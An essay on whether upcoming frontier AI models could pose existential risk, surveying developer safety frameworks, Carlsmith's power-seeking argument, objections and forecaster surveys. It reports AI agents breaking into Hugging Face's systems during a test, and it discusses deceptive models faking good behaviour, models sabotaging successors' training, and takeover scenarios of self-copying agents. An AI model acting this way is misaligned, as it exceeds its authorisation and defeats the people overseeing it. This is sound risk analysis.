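# Whether the next AI models could pose an existential risk, and how a developer's judgement of that risk should affect release

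## The question and the terms it uses

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind train many of the best-known ones, and each company follows one model with a stronger one, often within months. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think AI could one day kill everyone or take control of the future away from humanity. So before each release, someone has to judge whether the new model could contribute to such a disaster. The developer judges first because it has the model before anyone else. People disagree about how much that judgement is worth and how it should affect whether, how and when the model is released.

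An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanent loss of control to AI systems would count even if everyone survived. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity might still recover.

### Present models, the next ones and distant ones

Public argument about AI and extinction often runs together three claims:

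- Models now in use could cause an existential catastrophe.
- The next generation could. These are models in training, in testing or in use inside a company, which their developer expects to be stronger than anything it has released.
- Much more capable systems could do so eventually.

An engineer might believe that AI systems able to run laboratories, factories and power grids without human help could one day displace humanity. She can consistently think that neither the model she uses at work nor its successor poses this threat, because both depend on data centres that people run and can switch off. But if the dangerous systems arrive through a series of ordinary releases, one of those releases will be the first that could pose the threat, and she needs a way to tell which one. A theoretical argument about far more capable systems will not identify that release, and a good safety record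 for present models is weak evidence about their successors.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took a position close to hers, though about catastrophic risk. It said that even the most powerful models of the day were not yet capable enough to pose such risks, but that the coming years could bring fast changes that would be hard to predict. It did not rule out such risks from the next generation of models.

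Two years later, the first half of that statement was out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports one expert-led test in which the model built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. The strongest public models of December 2026 are at least that capable.

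AI companies have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included notes on how it covered unreleased models. The claim about the next generation is therefore about models that companies have already built or partly built.

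### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for their own ends. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users would not accept. It does not require malice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. This behaviour was misaligned regardless of what caused it.

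Misuse and misalignment call for different defences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on three defences against malicious users: refusals that users cannot easily get around, monitoring of use, and limiting access to people the company trusts. For a misaligned model, the company may argue that the model cannot carry out the harmful task alone, that its training has made it reliably well-behaved, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have been given access to it or have stolen it. A misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still building it, so OpenAI applied its defences against misaligned action to Astra's internal development as well as to its release.

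Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development, unlike a throw of dice, has no fixed probability of disaster. He says the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, and the chance of losing control depends on careful training, how well people can look inside the model, and whether its developers will hold it back. If he is right, nobody can answer "could this model cause a catastrophe?" without specifying who will have the model and under what protections.

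### Why company policies stop short of extinction

Most developers write their policies to address catastrophes. OpenAI's threshold is "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm on that scale would be a historic disaster, but humanity would survive it.

The main reason is practical. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if staff can identify a causal path from it to severe harm and can build tests that closely reflect the potential for that harm. Testers can find out whether a model helps a beginner with the steps of making a known pathogen. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would end civilisation, because that outcome would depend on years of events outside the model. The law is another reason, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier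 developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

A lower bar also helps guard against larger disasters, since a developer that prevents an engineered outbreak from killing thousands has prevented it from killing billions. This argument is weaker for a model that quietly gains influence over how its developer trains the next one, because such a model might cause no measurable damage until very late.

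Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" differently, to mean the most severe potential harms, with existential threats as an example. Two companies that both call a model's catastrophic risk low may therefore be talking about events of very different sizes.

### The stages at which a model can do harm

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment needs dividing further, because giving a few dozen organisations access to a model differs from publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

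**Training.** In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, many of which involve running code or using tools. A model can therefore act on other computers before its training is finished. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of internal development and testing grow with capability, and it paused this kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It has since built a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Stopping the run does not undo what the model has already done on other computers.

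**Internal deployment** means that a developer's employees use a new model for their own work, often before the public can and sometimes without any public release. Anthropic expects most of the near-term danger from misaligned models to come from internal deployment, because a model in wide use at an AI company has opportunities to manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The developer can switch the model off at once, but a flaw it has planted in a successor remains until somebody finds it.

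In a **limited release**, the developer gives access to selected outside users. It knows who they are and can cut any of them off. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

**Public access** means that anyone can use the model, but it still runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but cannot take back an answer that a user has saved or undo an attack that a user has carried out.

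**Release of weights** permanently ends the developer's control over a model. Anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Theft of the weights has the same result, which is why safety policies cover how a model is stored as well as how it is used.

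A developer that misjudges a model can correct the mistake at any of these stages except the last, if it notices in time and people can repair the harm already done.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each one requires. Its core is an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will not proceed until certain protections are in place. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example with four parts.

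The capability threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The ideal test would ask people without expertise to build such a weapon, half of them with the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers therefore give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails these would fail the harder one. If the model does have the ability, the developer may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. Under the promise to halt, a developer that cannot provide these protections must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, this means pausing earlier, at the first warning signs.

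People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can agree to such a commitment, because it requires protections only once the ability appears. If the ability never appears, the commitment requires little more than the tests.

When a model fails easy tasks, developers have some reassurance that it lacks a dangerous capability. Once it passes them, that reassurance is gone, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. Developers have begun to ask instead for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's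 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as something the company is working towards but cannot yet produce to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

The research group METR compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The count includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

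### OpenAI: High and Critical

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets two thresholds in each of three areas. "High" means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. "Critical" means it opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
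| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

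A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its requirements, but only if doing so adds no meaningful risk overall and OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than the rival.

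For Critical models, the rule is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework does not specify those safeguards, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let other work continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described the revision of the framework as future work. It is hard to say whether the partial pause satisfied the rule, because the published framework did not include the standard that safeguards had to meet to end a full pause.

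### Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of these ways. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version in METR's comparison, has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. For example, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

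METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. However, the company's 2024 wording, which the Carnegie Endowment primer reproduces, allowed an alternative to halting. If a model reached a test's warning level before the protections were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

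### Anthropic: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic brought version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to create new ones;
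- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where sabotage could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- automated research in key fields, for now tested only on AI research itself.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

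For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, typically requiring "a strong argument" that the harm will not happen, and Anthropic declines to commit to following them on its own. In November 2026 the company activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

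Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company weakened this commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic still reserves the freedom to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so the decision depends on its own judgement at the time.

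## Theoretical arguments for and against an existential risk from the next model

Developers have no test that shows whether a model could end human control, so the case for an existential risk rests mostly on reasoning about what very capable systems would do. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided that reasoning into six premises in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report covers the period up to 2070 and gives each premise a probability, so critics can say which one they reject.

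### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans, carry them out, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability below assumes that the premises before it are true.

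1. Capability (0.65): it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (0.80): people have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment (0.40): it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Harm (0.65): some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
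5. Loss of control (0.40): the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe (0.95): that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5% by 2070.

The argument assumes that power is useful for almost any aim. A system that wants to finish a large project does better if it has money and computers and nobody can interrupt it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but has no aim of spreading, whereas a capable system with the wrong aims would work against the people trying to contain it.

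Carlsmith was uncertain about these numbers. Using low and high values for each premise gave a probability from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Estimates based on long chains of premises have known biases. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. His estimate could also be too high, because he suspected that such specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the risk with were already worried about it.

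By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate of existential risk from AI to more than 10%. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits.

### From any system by 2070 to one model next year

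These estimates cover every system that anyone builds over decades, while a release decision concerns one. If the capability and incentive premises were now certain, Carlsmith's other four numbers would multiply to about 0.099, roughly double his original result. That 10% would still cover all the APS systems people build before 2070. If twenty generations of systems shared it equally, each would carry about half a percent.

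The risk would not be spread equally across models. A model too weak to take control carries almost none of it, and the first one strong enough may carry a great deal. The probability for the next model depends on where it falls in that sequence, which Carlsmith's product of probabilities does not measure. Each premise has to be reassessed for the particular system.

### Capability and incentives

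In July 2025, a sceptic could reject the argument's first premise. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that gains from larger training runs were shrinking and that general intelligence was still far off. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

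Most of this debate is now out of date. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by August 2026 frontier models were beginning to automate research and produce original discoveries. GPT-6 Astra is already very good at hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. Whether current methods lead to general intelligence matters less now that they have produced models with these abilities.

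The incentive premise is even easier to accept, because developers now sell agents and use them for their own work. Carlsmith's main doubt was that companies might instead do most tasks with collections of narrow tools that never plan.

Strategic awareness is harder to establish from outside. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it partly as a claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A model could know this and still have no plan to gain power. The capability premise is therefore partly settled for the next model, and the dispute shifts to what the model would do with its abilities and whether anyone could stop it.

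### Alignment

For a single release, the alignment premise concerns whether that particular model would seek power in any situation it is likely to meet. Carlsmith gave the general premise a probability of only 0.40 because he saw several ways it could be false. Training hard against visible power-seeking might work well enough. Limits on what a system can do and where it operates might prevent power-seeking that training misses. A system could successfully fake good behaviour only if it cared about being deployed, expected to gain from it, and escaped notice by people looking for such deception.

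Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well without letting anyone choose the aims that produce those outputs. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but produced a species that invents calorie-free sweeteners. An AI could behave as its developers wish throughout training and still pursue quite different aims once it has more options.

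David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the usefulness of power for many aims does not establish that a trained system will seek it, let alone seek enough of it to disempower humanity. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that the mathematical results people cite to justify this inference fail to do so. This is a good objection to treating power-seeking as proved, but it leaves open how a particular model behaves, which theory alone probably cannot settle.

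Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the possibility that AI systems will gain access without permission is no longer hypothetical. This weakens the objection that such behaviour is too specific to expect, though one attack during a test does not demonstrate a lasting aim of gaining power. Most current models also seem well-meaning most of the time. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, how much we can infer from this about much stronger systems was one of the main disagreements in a November debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil.

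Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks better grading of models' work, and fixes for the tricks they use to score well without doing the task, will help for the next few generations. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitted in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). These judgements by people close to the work support concern about the next few models more than they support a confident estimate of the risk from the next one.

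### Harm and the chance to respond

Carlsmith thought failures causing less than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would come first and that people would respond to them. He describes a loop in which an AI system steals money or seizes some infrastructure, people contain it, and then products are recalled, laws change and companies adopt new practices. Nuclear accidents led to similar changes in nuclear power.

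Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor add that people can control a system in many ways even if they cannot verify its aims. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and rejects the view that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The essay lists controls such as auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a process when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An operator can apply all of these without solving alignment.

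The events of 2026 gave this objection some support. People noticed the July attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work during the year. But the attack happened despite the controls around the agents, so controls that look good in a list may not work in practice.

Carlsmith names two ways the loop could fail. Safer methods may be more expensive or produce less capable systems, which puts careful developers behind careless ones. And a system with long-term aims may behave well for as long as it expects to lose an open conflict. In that case, the visible harm described in the premise is no longer a necessary stage, because the first serious misbehaviour could come when the system is already strong enough to win. Carlsmith wrote about deployed systems, so for a single model this premise must also cover internal use.

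### Loss of control

The two sides differ most on this premise when the subject is the coming year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how long an invention takes to change the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their work, divides this process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals adopt the products early, while whole organisations and habits adapt later. Electric motors existed in the 1880s, but *AI as Normal Technology* dates the gains in factory productivity to the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them.

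They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people dominate other species because they have tools and institutions, and that people can use AI as one more tool. Intelligence alone would not give an AI system access to weapons, money or machinery. Narayanan still defended this position in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

They therefore prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, to keeping advanced AI in a few hands, which would concentrate power and leave single points of failure. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. On this view, a developer that withholds a model from defenders could make a disaster more likely.

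The argument that adoption is slow has held up reasonably well in 2026 as an account of economic change in general. Slow adoption offers less protection against a takeover, because an attacker needs a hospital to have a computer on a network but doesn't need it to redesign its procedures. The agents that entered Hugging Face did not need any customer to adopt them. Slow adoption also does not restrain a model inside its own developer, where researchers give it access on the first day because they want to use it.

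*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a large group of a company's internal AI agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet-dependent infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk. Every stage of the scenario after the first needs abilities that no model has yet demonstrated, and the scenario relies on a rapid series of improvements to supply them.

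A takeover also needs physical work. Carlsmith argues that a system can pay, persuade or threaten people to do it, and that it might gain much of its power peacefully by selling useful services. This would take any single model a while, but less time if thousands of companies already relied on it. Wide adoption therefore makes this route easier, and also makes the model look more ordinary.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that while an AI system is too weak to take control, engineers can test safety methods on it, see them fail and try again. Once a system is strong enough to take control, a failure may leave nobody able to try again. They conclude that engineers must learn everything they need from weaker systems, which are not a fair test, and that the first system strong enough will be the first real trial. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back to repair.

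They are right that a success rate on weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones. How much this matters depends on how different the strong system is from the ones before it. If the last models below the line resemble the first above it, engineers will have practised on something close to the real case. Defenders may also have other AI systems of similar strength, although those could share the same flaw if the same methods produced them. The argument does not show that the next model is over the line, but it gives a developer a strong reason to want a margin of safety, because the developer won't know beforehand which side its model is on.

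### Extinction and permanent loss

Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.95 to his final premise, that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could reject this premise by arguing that the AI systems in charge would create a good future, perhaps because intelligent minds converge on good aims, but Carlsmith doubted that they would.

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied the narrower question of extinction in 2025. Their working hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Vermeer explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

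- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. People are too dispersed, and the warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens** were a plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, but a combination might approach 100%. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
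- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave habitable places. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would not, if an AI could arrange their manufacture without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

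The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the RAND study starts in the wrong place, because once AI has control, it can order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done with simple weapons. It needs no clever pathogen and has no reason to hurry. The argument is persuasive about what follows a takeover, but it assumes the takeover and so gives no evidence that one is likely.

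RAND's last requirement, that the AI can survive without people, matters most for the next model. An AI that wiped out humanity in 2027 would lose the people who run its power stations and replace its chips. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI by then to control robots at simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Maintaining a power grid is far harder. Progress in hacking has brought AI closer to meeting another requirement, control of key systems, at least where those systems are connected to networks. But the survival requirement makes extinction by an independent AI look much less likely in the near term than the general argument suggests. This reasoning does not apply to loss of control to a system that keeps people working, since that system would not need to survive without them.

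### Automated research as a reason to expect a jump

Most of the replies above depend on people having time to notice failures and institutions having time to respond. Automated AI research could take that time away.

The argument begins with the observation that AI systems are learning to do AI research. They write code, run experiments and suggest the next ones, and a developer can run many copies at once, day and night. If they speed up research, the next model arrives sooner or is stronger, and it speeds up research further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of it software. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it might soon be possible to build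 a system able to develop its own successor.

The loop can matter for a release decision before it is complete. If research goes twice as fast and a company keeps to its old schedule, the next model will be two ordinary steps ahead of the last one, so the evidence from the last one will be less useful.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about when the loop is complete. Let *R* be all the research done so far and *A* the ability of AI systems to do more of it. Suppose *A* grows as *R* to the power *r*, and that AI does all the research, so that *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*:

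$$A = R^{r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{r}$$

The time needed to double the total research then changes by a factor of 2^(1−r) with each doubling. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and progress explodes until something outside the model stops it. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before, so progress does not explode even though the same loop exists.

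In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gives reasons to expect the slower case. One is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that large increases in computing power may produce much smaller increases in intelligence. In AI research, even a large number of artificial researchers would still have to share the computers they use for experiments.

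In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes that models' weakness at basic learning has made them less productive. He also says that people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work misunderstand what jobs involve.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be true of jobs, but it does not answer Christiano, whose scenario needs a few companies to lose control of their own systems and does not need the labour market to change first.

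Axios reported that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure, though AI was starting to do some parts of the loop. AI's growing role has weakened the objection that it cannot contribute to AI research. Thorstad's bottlenecks are still a serious objection to an intelligence explosion. Measured capability trends are only indirect evidence about *r*, because they also reflect spending on more computers.

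### Is the next model only a little stronger?

A developer's most practical reassurance is an argument from continuity. The last model has been in use for months without causing a catastrophe, and the new one is only slightly stronger, so it will probably not cause one either.

People reason this way about most products, usually correctly. It also fits a warning from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They were surprised that disappointment with GPT-5 had persuaded people to adopt their view, and questioned how reliable those people's evidence was if one product update could change their minds about where AI was heading. For the same reason, an impressive release should not cause panic.

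But the argument can fail even when each step is small. Suppose each release is 99% likely to be safe given that the previous one was. The chance that twenty releases in a row are all safe is then 0.99^20, or about 82%, although no single step would have looked unusual.

Small gains can also produce large changes in what a system can finish. If an attack has fifty stages that must all succeed, a model that gets each stage right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per stage, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Self-copying has a sharper threshold. If each copy of an escaped model sets up 0.9 new copies on average before defenders remove it, the spread dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until defenders improve or the model runs out of computers. These examples are simplified, since real agents can retry a failed stage and real defenders adapt, but they show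 why anyone who calls a model "slightly stronger" should specify the measure.

A harder problem is that an older model may have been "seen to be safe" either because it had acceptable aims or because it could not have got away with causing harm. Its record looks the same in both cases, but only good aims are reassuring about a stronger successor. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about timing is strongest here.

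Some evidence would help to decide between the two views:

| Question | Favours continuity | Favours a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How did the new model improve? | Small gains on long, complete tasks | Sudden success at whole tasks that earlier models never finished |
| How did the developer build it? | Similar methods, with people doing most of the research | New methods, or much faster research by AI |
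| Why was the old model safe? | It had real opportunities to do harm and did not take them | It lacked the ability, or it behaved worse when it seemed to be unobserved |
| How have failures changed? | They worsen slowly, and overseers catch them early | Overseers find them late or by accident |

OpenAI's experience with Astra in 2026 is evidence for both sides. Within one generation, the safeguards in the company's published framework were no longer adequate for the model. But OpenAI recognised this before the public release and restricted some of the work, as people who trust gradual progress would hope. To rely on its last model's record, a developer would have to show that the new model resembles the old one in the abilities that matter, and that the old one stayed safe for some reason other than being too weak to do serious harm.

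## What forecasters and AI researchers estimate

Several groups have tried to estimate the risk by asking many people for probabilities. Individual experts disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Surveys can show where most people fall between them, but the large ones cover decades of AI development, so anyone applying their figures to a single release has to convert them first.

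### AI researchers in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest survey of the field, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Many of them received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random:

| What the respondent had to give a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
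|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances of any kind, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

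Respondents' estimates also varied widely. Depending on how the question was worded, between 41% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the means far above the medians.

Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, offered a $50 reward, and found no sign of a large bias. They are more worried about whether AI researchers can forecast at all. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116, almost seventy years later, even though the two events are nearly the same.

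### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT was released. The 169 participants were 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics.

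Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the exact outcomes. Extinction meant that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The median answers were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
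| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

A permanent loss of control that left most people alive would not count as extinction here, which may be one reason the experts' 3% is lower than the 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion, even though participants worked in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

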